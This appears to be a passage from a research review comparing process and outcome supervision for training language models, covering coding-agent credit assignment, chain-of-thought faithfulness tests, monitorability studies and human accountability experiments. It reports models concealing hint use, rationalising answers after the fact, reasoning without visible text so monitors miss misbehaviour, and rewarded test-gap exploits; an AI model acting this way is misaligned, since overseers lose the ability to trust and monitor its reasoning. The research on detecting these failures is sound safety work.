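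A test result doesn't show which edit fixed the bug. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) notes that an attempt may involve tens or hundreds of steps, and trains a PRM to grade them against a rubric. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, instead use the fact that software can often return to an earlier state. Their method restores the code to the point just before a decision, has the agent take a different action and continue from there, and runs the tests on both versions:

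advantage of the original action = original result − alternative result

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the original attempt passes and the alternative fails, the action gets +1. If both pass, it gets 0, because the choice made no difference. The method tests at most four decisions per attempt, favouring those where the policy was uncertain and those that changed files. All other steps get the ordinary outcome-based advantage.

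Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Training | Problems solved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Final tests only (GRPO) | 36.4% | 188 |
| Final tests only, trained for longer | 36.7% | 321 |
| Adding SWE-TRACE's rubric PRM | 39.1% | 233 |
| Adding replayed alternatives | 41.7% | 321 |

The second and fourth rows can be compared fairly because both runs used the same hardware and training time. Replay scored five points higher, even though GRPO had time for 58% more ordinary attempts. The rubric PRM probably also beats GRPO at equal compute, since extra training helped GRPO so little, but Li and colleagues didn't test this directly. Combining the PRM with replay solved 44.9% of the problems.

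Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that step rewards from rollouts performed worse than ordinary GRPO in mathematics once they counted the extra computation. One likely reason for the difference is that rollouts made up most of the text their models generated, while replay took only about 41% of the GPU time in the software experiment. But GRPO also did better in mathematics with far fewer rollouts, so the longer software tasks may have gained more from step credit.

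The advantage depends on replay being reliable and not using too many resources. Li and colleagues trained only on tasks that gave consistent results when repeated. In a smaller experiment, replay still outperformed GRPO, 34.8% to 33.4%, when restoring and rerunning the code took twice the resources. At four times the resources, replay fell slightly behind, at 33.2%. Replay would also reward an edit that exploited a gap in the tests, because each action is scored only by whether the tests pass.

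The evidence from medicine is less complete. FaithMed trained with each reward for the same number of updates, but the step rewards also required a language model to grade every step. The gains show that step rewards can help where sources matter, but not that they are the best use of a fixed compute budget.

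## Do written steps show how the model reached its answer?

Supporters of process supervision expect that rewarding sound steps will make a model reason soundly. This follows only if the model reaches its answer through the steps it writes. If the model computes the answer first and then writes an argument for it, step rewards will improve the argument without changing how the model reaches the answer.

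People who oppose basing rewards on the trace also need it to show how the model reached its answer, because they want to use it as evidence of what the model is doing. Supporters of outcome supervision need this less, since they can train a model without believing its traces. But DeepSeek's argument that R1-Zero found new ways of reasoning relies partly on what R1-Zero wrote in its traces.

Many researchers assume that a model's written steps show how it reached its answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this assumption, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some high-stakes fields, at 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

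### Three properties of a trace

A trace can be good in three separate ways:

| Property | Question | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does each step follow from the problem and the earlier steps? | A person, program or PRM checks the text |
| Causal role | Would the answer change if the step changed? | Edit the step and let the model continue |
| Disclosure | Does the trace mention what influenced the answer? | Put a hint in the prompt and look for it in the trace |

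Faithfulness includes causal role and disclosure, but not validity. In the face-mask problem, the line about Tyrion's "2 days in a day" is invalid, but the model may still have used it to get 12. To find out, a researcher could change the first line from 6 masks a day to 7 and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 14, the model is using the written number. If it stays at 12, the model probably got 12 some other way.

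A process reward model checks only validity, so even a perfect one could approve a trace that had no effect on the answer.

### Editing the trace

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the steps Anthropic's Claude models wrote affected their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they cut the steps short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the missing part. If it stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Paraphrasing checks whether the model was relying on something in the exact wording that a reader would miss.

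In earlier work, models' measured dependence on their traces didn't rise steadily with size. A model with 13 billion parameters depended on its trace more than smaller and larger models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion, according to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which set out to check whether the pattern holds for other families of models. By contrast, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their steps more, whatever their later training. *Lie to Me* concludes from the earlier work that faithfulness also depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning, so it isn't a fixed property of a model.

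The results of these tests depend partly on how hard the task is for the model. A model that can add 36 and 59 without writing anything will answer 95 whether or not a researcher deletes its working, so its skill at arithmetic will make it look unfaithful.

Deleting text can also remove useful computation. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that when Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition problems without any reasoning, its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% if the prompt included meaningless filler such as a list of numbers. The filler gave the network more positions to compute at before answering. Some of the benefit of a long trace could therefore come from its length rather than its content, so editing a step without changing its length is a fairer test than deleting it.

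Another weakness of editing is that it shows how the model responds to the new text, not necessarily how it got the original answer. Some researchers instead remove the knowledge behind a step from the model and check whether its answer changes. A thesis on explaining language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), calls the property this test measures parametric faithfulness and the one editing measures contextual faithfulness. Training models to improve on one or the other showed that the two are related, but asymmetrically, so a good score on one test doesn't establish a good score on the other.

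### Looking inside the network

Researchers can sometimes compare a trace with the network's internal computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) identified patterns of activity that correspond to concepts and traced how they influence one another. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. Replacing the Texas representation with one of California changed the answer to Sacramento, so the intermediate step was helping to determine the answer.

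The same study found that the model described its own arithmetic incorrectly. To add 36 and 59, the network used two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but had to develop its own way of doing it.

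This is a clear example of a valid explanation with no causal role. However, the model gave it after answering, so it isn't a trace in the usual sense. The study's other examples are closer to the question. In a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, represented inside the network. For the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

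A training method that rewards valid steps could reinforce working backwards from an answer, because the resulting steps may all look correct. The demonstrations of this behavior cover only a few prompts, so they don't show how often a model works backwards. Even on a short prompt, the method used to trace the model's computation captures only a fraction of it. A person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words, and reasoning traces can be a thousand times as long.

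### Influences that the trace leaves out

Researchers usually test whether a trace discloses what influenced an answer by planting a hint in the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common version. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then ask it again, adding a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an option it didn't choose. If it switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and they check whether the trace mentions that influence.

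*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. The hint might lead the model to write down reasons for C, and those reasons might then produce the answer. A model can also mention the professor without being influenced. Searching for a mention of the hint therefore doesn't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

A doctor who reads a sound argument for a diagnosis would want to know that the model started from a colleague's guess, so leaving this out of the written steps matters for monitoring. It matters less for process supervision if the argument determines the diagnosis.

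Reasoning models seem to do better than older chat models on these tests. *Lie to Me* describes one study that found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than comparable models without extended reasoning, but the study used only one type of hint on one set of questions. Another study found that private traces may be more faithful than the visible answers that follow them. The compromise of supervising only the visible answer may therefore mean supervising the less accurate account of how the model reached it.

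### When the model has to write

The best argument for trusting a trace is that a model has to write out its reasoning when a task is hard enough. Korbak and colleagues add that the most severe harms would probably require sophisticated planning, so they are more likely to need written reasoning than a small lapse such as following a professor's hint.

The evaluation organisation METR tested this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It adapted an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions that were too hard for it, with a clue that gave away the answer. Claude often used simple clues without mentioning them. But the questions were multiple-choice, so some lucky guesses could have looked like undisclosed use of the clue. METR replaced the questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, and kept only those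 that a model got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue.

METR also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser. To measure how much a model needed to write, the researchers estimated the probability it assigned to the clue's answer when it had to respond immediately. They called a clue trivial if that probability was 99% or more, and counted it as requiring written reasoning if it was 1% or less. All the clues they took from Anthropic's experiment were trivial.

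They then used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one required the trace to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepted a trace that showed every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2":

| What the trace says | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| The image seems to indicate 23 | Faithful | Faithful |
| In a dream it had to multiply 8 by 2, and then it adds 7 | Unfaithful | Faithful |
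| Divine inspiration gave it 23 | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B were not reliably faithful in the strict sense, even with difficult clues, but they were almost always faithful in the relaxed sense. Among 21,272 attempts with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors. When a model needs written reasoning to use a clue, its working therefore seems certain to appear in the trace, but the model may not say honestly where that working came from.

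Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read each trace without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It identified 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue, and about 99% even when the clue was trivial. It also correctly judged that 96.2% of the other attempts had not used one. A trace that fails the strict test can therefore still show what the model did.

The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use. If one attempt in 1,000 used a clue, 100,000 attempts would include 100 such cases, and the detector would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag about 3,800 attempts that used no clue, so only about one alarm in 39 would be correct.

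METR's choice of problems probably also helped. A model that can't solve a hard problem will struggle to write a convincing solution that ends in 4,056, but it can much more easily write a plausible case for either side of a policy question. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) provides some support for this. It compared models that reason in text with models that reason in internal states that nobody can read, and tested how well monitors could tell whether a model had relied on a hint. The monitors' success depended more on the task (for example, whether the right answer limits the reasoning that could support it) and on access to the network's internals than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down.

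METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often than they normally would.

### Reasoning without visible text

The argument from necessity gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute tested this before release by giving models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

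This is a large change in METR's terms. A clue that required written reasoning in 2025 might be trivial for Astra, so its trace could leave out the steps as well as the source. Researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment with harder clues to learn whether METR's result of three failures in 21,272 holds for current models.

In the institute's own report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. Google DeepMind has also said that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors (凤凰网科技).

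Improving a model may also make its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text more accurately are also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. RL and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its trace contains. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

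Forty minutes of competition mathematics is still much less work than an agent does over many hours, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* found that traces stayed more informative when a hidden side task required a lot of reasoning and when an agent ran longer. The argument from necessity still holds for long tasks, but it covers a shrinking range of tasks.

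A model may write steps for a problem it could have solved without them. Process supervision of those steps then has less influence over how the model finds the answer. Human step labels mostly cover school and competition mathematics, where current models need written steps least.

### Does rewarding steps make them more faithful?

Step feedback could plausibly make written steps a better or worse record of how the model reached its answer. People tend to reject a solution that jumps to its conclusion, so step feedback could teach a model to write down work that it would otherwise do internally. Ought hoped for something like this when it proposed supervising reasoning at short intervals. But step feedback also rewards a step that looks good even if the model never uses it, while pure outcome supervision gives no extra reward for such a step.

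Training against step scores has already produced steps that don't help solve the problem, such as the "Happy Birthday" replies of Cheng and colleagues' model. A better process reward model (PRM) might have prevented these, but no PRM that reads only the text can detect whether the network uses that text to reach its answer.

Step scores from rollouts come closer than human labels to measuring a step's causal role, because a step that doesn't affect the outcome has an advantage (the change in the estimated chance of a correct answer) of about zero. Human labels are usually ranked higher because they are better at identifying valid steps. However, a high advantage doesn't show that a step explains anything, since a step that only states the right answer also gets one.

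Several experiments have trained models on traces and then measured faithfulness or monitorability:

- *Controllable Chains of Thought* trained models to imitate mathematical reasoning that another model had rewritten in the voices of various personas. Their traces became less informative, although nothing in the training asked for that.
- Anwar and colleagues applied their reward for predictive traces to ordinary models too, and the models' behaviour became easier to predict on three safety tests.
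- *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains three models with imitation, RL and a form of distillation to make their traces more informative. One model judges the traces during RL and three others judge them afterwards, which helps to show whether any gains depend on the training judge.

None of these experiments rewarded a model for sound steps, so they are only indirect evidence. They show that training on traces can raise or lower faithfulness, depending on what the model is rewarded for or learns to imitate. Imitating well-written steps doesn't guarantee faithful ones, so developers who want faithful steps may have to train for faithfulness directly.

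*Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent with themselves and suggests one way to do this. If an applicant's income is the stated reason for a loan decision in a trace, a program can change the income and check whether the decision changes as the trace implies. Training could then reward the model when the two agree. Another option, for structured tasks, is to translate the steps into symbols and have a separate program compute the answer from them, so that the steps cause the answer by design. *Lie to Me* notes that this option doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, where advocates most want process supervision.

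In a direct test, researchers would train some copies of a model on human judgements of steps and others on final answers until both groups were equally accurate. They would then alter numbers and claims in the written steps without changing their length, plant clues of varying difficulty, and separate the problems the models can solve without writing out steps from those they can't.

If the step-trained models wrote valid steps 95% of the time instead of 80%, and their answers followed the altered steps as often as before, process supervision would have improved reasoning that the models use. If validity rose by the same amount but the answers followed the altered steps 40% of the time instead of 70%, the training would mostly have taught the models to write better explanations. The result on problems that models can't solve without writing out steps would matter most for long tasks, and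 researchers would need to repeat the experiment as models learn to solve more of those problems without text.

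## Does training on results make reasoning harder to read?

A trace is useful as evidence only if someone can read it and it contains the reasoning that matters. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, from coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. A fluent trace that leaves out half the reasoning is legible but has poor coverage.

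The Google DeepMind researchers wrote a prompt that lets any capable language model score both properties. They first checked the scores on traces they had deliberately made worse, then scored several leading models on difficult benchmarks. The models did well, so the traces of leading models were still mostly readable in late 2025. The concern is that further training could change this.

### Why the wording can drift

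An outcome reward depends only on the answer. If a trace in plain English and a trace in private shorthand lead to the right answer equally often, they get the same reward on average. Only the habits the model learned from human text and any penalty for drifting from a reference model then keep the wording ordinary.

GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, includes such a penalty. For R1-Zero it was:

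penalty = 0.001 × (ρ − log ρ − 1)

Here ρ is the probability of the text under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. If the reference model gives the text twice the probability that the policy does, the part in brackets is 0.31 and the penalty is 0.0003. This is tiny compared with GRPO's advantages, whose magnitude is typically around 1.

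DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates, about 25 times during the run. The penalty therefore limited how fast the wording could change, but not how far it could eventually move from ordinary language.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives several reasons why a model's wording might change during training. One is that ordinary language isn't the shortest way to record a calculation, so a limit on length favours more compact wording. Another is that random noise in the training updates can slowly shift the wording without making it more useful. Requiring plain language will lower the model's accuracy if the odd wording helps it, but should barely affect accuracy if the wording drifted by chance.

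RL could also make traces more informative. A model that writes down a relevant fact can use it later, so rewarding right answers may encourage it to write down more. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies this possible benefit of RL on checkable answers.

### R1-Zero's mixed languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single trace. Its base model had learned from text in several languages, especially those two, and the reward didn't favour staying in one. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that this was particularly common when the training problems were in several languages.

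DeepSeek used two remedies when it trained R1. It began with thousands of readable, conversational examples, and then added a reward for consistency during RL:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

An English trace of 1,000 words that includes 50 Chinese ones scores 0.95 instead of 1. DeepSeek added this score to the rest of the reward, in which a right answer was worth 1. Switching languages for those 50 words would still increase the expected reward if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

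The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* tests the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same starting examples. The model's traces mixed languages steadily more as RL went on without the reward, but their language stayed consistent when the reward was used. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same in both runs, and coding performance was slightly worse with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer traces they can read.

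This is the most direct evidence that training on results can make reasoning harder to read, because the traces got worse during RL and a reward for wording prevented it. It also shows that readable examples alone aren't enough to keep reasoning readable. But the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of illegibility. The reward barely reduced performance, which suggests that mixing languages gave the model little or no advantage in mathematics and at most a slight one in coding.

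### Garbled traces

A trace made of English words in a meaningless order would get the full language reward. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an online essay about such text, quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that o3 learned to write this way because it was more efficient than English, since repeating a word would be inefficient. On this view, the wording drifted because nothing rewarded o3 for writing like a person.

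That explanation is plausible, but o3 is a poor test of it. OpenAI's safety training for o3 also selected traces partly for their content, so outcome rewards weren't the only influence on the model's wording. A few striking phrases also don't show how often the problem occurs.

A 2025 paper by Jose tried to measure the frequency in several models, and its figures for DeepSeek-R1 became widely cited. The model answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but used a different company to run the model:

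| | Original host (Targon) | New host (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Both hosts were supposed to be running the same model, so training can't explain the difference. The first host had probably set up the model badly. Jose found the new results convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its conclusions. Jose had also heard that the grader gave poor scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

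The garbled text doesn't seem to have been a better language for reasoning. About 70% of the least legible traces ended in wrong answers. On the questions where the original traces were worst, the first host's answers were wrong 78% of the time and the second's 48%.

Jose replied that odd text could still help a model more than writing nothing, even if clear text would help it more. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility barely correlated with accuracy overall. Clearer traces went with higher accuracy on some questions and lower accuracy on others.

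One commenter on the new results considers this kind of drift harmless because the text still has a structure that people could learn. If that is right, drift would make monitoring harder but not impossible. But each new model might need a new translation, and whoever monitors the model would have to know that the translation was right.

### Measuring traces during RL

Guan and colleagues measured something broader than legibility: whether a monitor can use a trace to predict a particular property of what the model does. If odd wording hides information that the monitor needs, the score should fall. If it is merely odd, the score should stay the same. The score is:

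g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor detects) × (share of other cases that it correctly clears)

A monitor that detects 90% of real cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.855. One that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Unlike the more common F1 score, this measure doesn't change just because the behaviour becomes rarer, so it allows a fair comparison of a model at different points in training.

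Some of the tests check whether the trace shows how the model solved a problem. Experts chose mathematics and physics questions whose answers are hard to guess, and listed every known method of solving each one. In one question, a muon lives for 2 × 10⁻⁶ seconds and travels 1,000 metres, and the model must find its speed. The experts identified three methods, each based on a different result from special relativity. If the model answers correctly, it has almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find that method in the trace. These tests leave out wrong answers because a model can choose a valid method and then make an arithmetic error.

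OpenAI tracked two of its large RL runs in this way, using early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both, average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked drop in the middle of the Codex Max run. Monitorability mostly rose and fell with the length of the traces.

o3's scores did fall on three of the simpler tests. On two of them the probable reason is that o3 wrote less as training went on. On the third, the behaviour that the monitor was looking for had almost disappeared, which made the score unreliable. Guan and colleagues later released a way of filtering out such noisy cases.

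These runs are evidence against the simple claim that more RL makes traces less informative. The researchers stress that the runs don't show RL is harmless at every scale, and they had no matching run with a different reward for comparison.

The study also found that, among finished models tested without tools, o3 had about the same trade-off between trace length and monitorability as Kimi K2 Thinking and a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. The strange phrases in o3's traces therefore didn't make it unusually hard to monitor, although the monitors were also OpenAI models and may have handled those phrases better than other models would.

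### Declines that RL may not explain

Since then, several developers and testers have reported that traces are becoming less useful. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews for *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute. They expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless someone intervened, and the weakening that the institute reported in December fits that forecast. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves but still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning.

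UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) bases the December findings on pre-release tests. These tests can show a decline from one model to the next, but they can't isolate the effect of outcome rewards because successive models differ in size, architecture, training data and RL all at once.

The decline that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra has the same limitation. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines the decline as the trace containing less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. That isn't mainly about legibility, because a trace can be in perfect English and still contain less of this information.

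There is better evidence for a cause in pretraining, in the link that OpenAI found in November 2026 between predicting text well and reasoning without writing. The study measured prediction by perplexity, which is lower when a base model is less uncertain about the next fragment of text:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of the actual next fragment)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely text fragments. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, so if this pattern holds, ordinary progress would reduce models' need to write out their reasoning, whatever reward the developer used afterwards.

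A model's architecture may also make its reasoning harder to read. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing the next token. This lets it do more steps of a calculation without writing them down. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how well its models reason without writing, along with the perplexity of its base models.

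RL's own effect is harder to determine. In March, OpenAI reported that a model's control over its reasoning trace rises with model size but falls quickly with more post-training (training after pretraining, including RL) and with longer reasoning. OpenAI's November study, however, linked RL to greater control. Whether more control reduces monitorability is also an open question, according to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026).

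DeepSeek's experiment showed that outcome-based RL can make the wording of a trace less readable. On the evidence so far, the recent losses of coverage are more likely due to stronger base models and new architectures, which would also affect a model trained on step rewards.

### Keeping traces readable

Of the remedies whose drawbacks have been measured, a language reward has the smallest, but it only counts words. It is also direct pressure on the trace, as Korbak and colleagues define it. It seems to be one of the milder kinds, because a model can satisfy it without changing what it reveals. A reward for clear writing would address more of the problem, but it would need a learned judge, which the model could exploit.

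Readable initial examples give RL a better starting point, and DeepSeek's experiment suggests combining them with a measure that applies throughout training. A developer could also keep the original reference model and increase the penalty for drifting from it. But that penalty applies to every change in the text, including better reasoning, so it would probably slow learning more than a reward aimed at wording would.

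A summary written by a second model is easier for users to read and leaves the original trace unchanged, but it may make confused reasoning look tidier than it was. Outsiders also can't check the original trace if a company provides only summaries. Guan and colleagues had to leave the Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and the Claude 4 series out of their comparison because the companies' APIs provided only summaries.

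A stricter approach would have the second model paraphrase each step before the policy continues from it. The policy could then gain little from private shorthand, because the paraphrase would remove it. This would roughly double the text generated, and any mistake in a paraphrase would become part of the solution. A fall in accuracy could mean that the policy had been relying on wording that readers didn't understand.

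None of these methods restores reasoning that the model never wrote down. To address this, Guan and colleagues suggest using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. The smaller model can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run, which they call a monitorability tax. They also found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them substantially improved monitorability in many of their tests.

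Anwar and colleagues would instead train the model to write more informative traces. They argue that training shapes traces to produce good outputs, so their usefulness to a monitor is a by-product that developers shouldn't expect to last. Rewarding predictive traces improved monitorability, even in models that had lost it for reasons other than shorter traces. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the network's internal activity, which could help when the text alone isn't enough.

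## What studies of people found about judging process and outcome

Managers, teachers and regulators also have to choose between judging how people work and judging what they achieve. Psychologists call it process accountability when people expect to justify how they reached a decision, and outcome accountability when they expect to answer only for the results. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces errors in judgement, has no effect or makes them worse. In most experiments at the time, process accountability worked better. Later studies have made this advantage less certain, especially for difficult and unpredictable tasks.

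### The early experiments

In 1992 Simonson and Staw studied escalating commitment, the tendency to keep putting money into a failing project because one has already spent so much on it. Some participants expected an interview about how they had decided (process accountability), and others expected to explain why they had succeeded or failed. According to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), process accountability reduced escalation. One plausible reason is that people who must answer for a bad result can still hope that carrying on will prove them right.

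In 1996, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge the attitudes of others and say how confident they were. Researchers often cite the study as evidence for process accountability, but Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that it found no gain in overall accuracy. In one experiment, process accountability improved calibration, which is good if statements that people call 70% likely turn out to be true about 70% of the time. In the other, it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. Process-accountable participants also used irrelevant information more often.

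Outcome accountability can encourage selfishness too. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments for someone else. Those who expected to explain the likely outcome felt freer to act as they liked than those who expected to explain their reasoning, so they took more risks that would probably profit themselves at the investor's expense.

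Patil and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, process-accountable participants didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to find reasons that anyone would accept. Employees usually know the approved method and can follow it without thinking. The second reason is that process-accountable participants typically expected an interview, while those judged on results sometimes got only a cash bonus. The interview may have made people feel that the researchers valued their views, which could account for some of the benefit of process accountability.

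The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people know about their audience. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger predicted in 1989 that people who know their audience's view will simply move towards it. They expected people who don't know it to consider several sides and criticise their own reasoning in advance, and people who have already committed themselves to mostly defend their position. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability works best when people respect the audience, don't know its views, and learn, before they decide, that they will have to answer to it.

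### Simple and complex judgements

In three experiments, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Participants judged items from several cues. In an elemental task, each cue adds a fixed amount to the right answer. Hoffmann and colleagues later used a task of this kind, in which people estimated how poisonous a bug was from features such as the length of its legs and wings:

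toxicity = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

Each x is the value of one feature, from 0 to 5. A bug with values of 5, 2, 0 and 1 has a toxicity of 27. In a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on the others. For example, long legs might be a bad sign only on a bug that also has long wings.

De Langhe and colleagues found that people held accountable for their process made better judgements than people held accountable for outcomes in elemental tasks, where the effects of the cues add together, but not in configural tasks, where they don't. They explain that process accountability encourages people to work out how much each cue matters, which helps only in elemental tasks. The effect also varied with people's analytical intelligence and how much they favoured rational thinking.

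Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability. Their participants made 250 practice judgements and saw the correct answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 of these judgements, chosen at random, well enough for another person to reproduce them. All participants then judged new bugs. Their typical errors, on a scale from 0 to 50, were:

| Task | Participants | Had to explain | Did not |
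|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 97 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Elemental | 110 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

(A third group in the configural experiment, which only divided some of its estimates among the cues, had an error of 5.7.)

Explaining didn't improve accuracy in either task, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect over a benefit. People who gave better explanations weren't more accurate either. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found an advantage for process accountability because outcome accountability made people worse. But 20 explanations may have been too few to change how people judged. All the participants also earned money for accuracy, so even the comparison group was partly accountable for results.

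### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The strongest evidence for outcome accountability comes from forecasting. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people to three kinds of accountability in a tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. The forecasters estimated the probability of up to 137 events, such as a North Korean missile test, and could update their estimates as news came in. They all took a 90-minute forecasting course that taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened before.

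The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ (probability given to an answer − 1 if it was right, or 0 if it was wrong)²

The sum covers all the possible answers, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75% to an event that happens, and 25% to it not happening, scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

The outcome group received these scores. The process group received a score out of 100. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the course. In the hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

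| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Times a reader changed a forecast after reading a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The gap between the outcome and process groups was smaller for individual forecasters than for group averages, at about 0.02. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues think its members felt freer to drop standard methods when these stopped working.

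The process group wrote more persuasive comments. When readers changed their forecasts, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the comment. Process accountability therefore helped knowledge spread, even though the process group's own forecasts were less accurate.

The comparison depends on how well the process score measured good forecasting, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system. In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate, so the guidelines probably had some value. But the process group got scores only once a month, while the outcome group got them about three times a month. More people also dropped out of the process group (22% of those who worked alone, compared with 14% in the outcome group).

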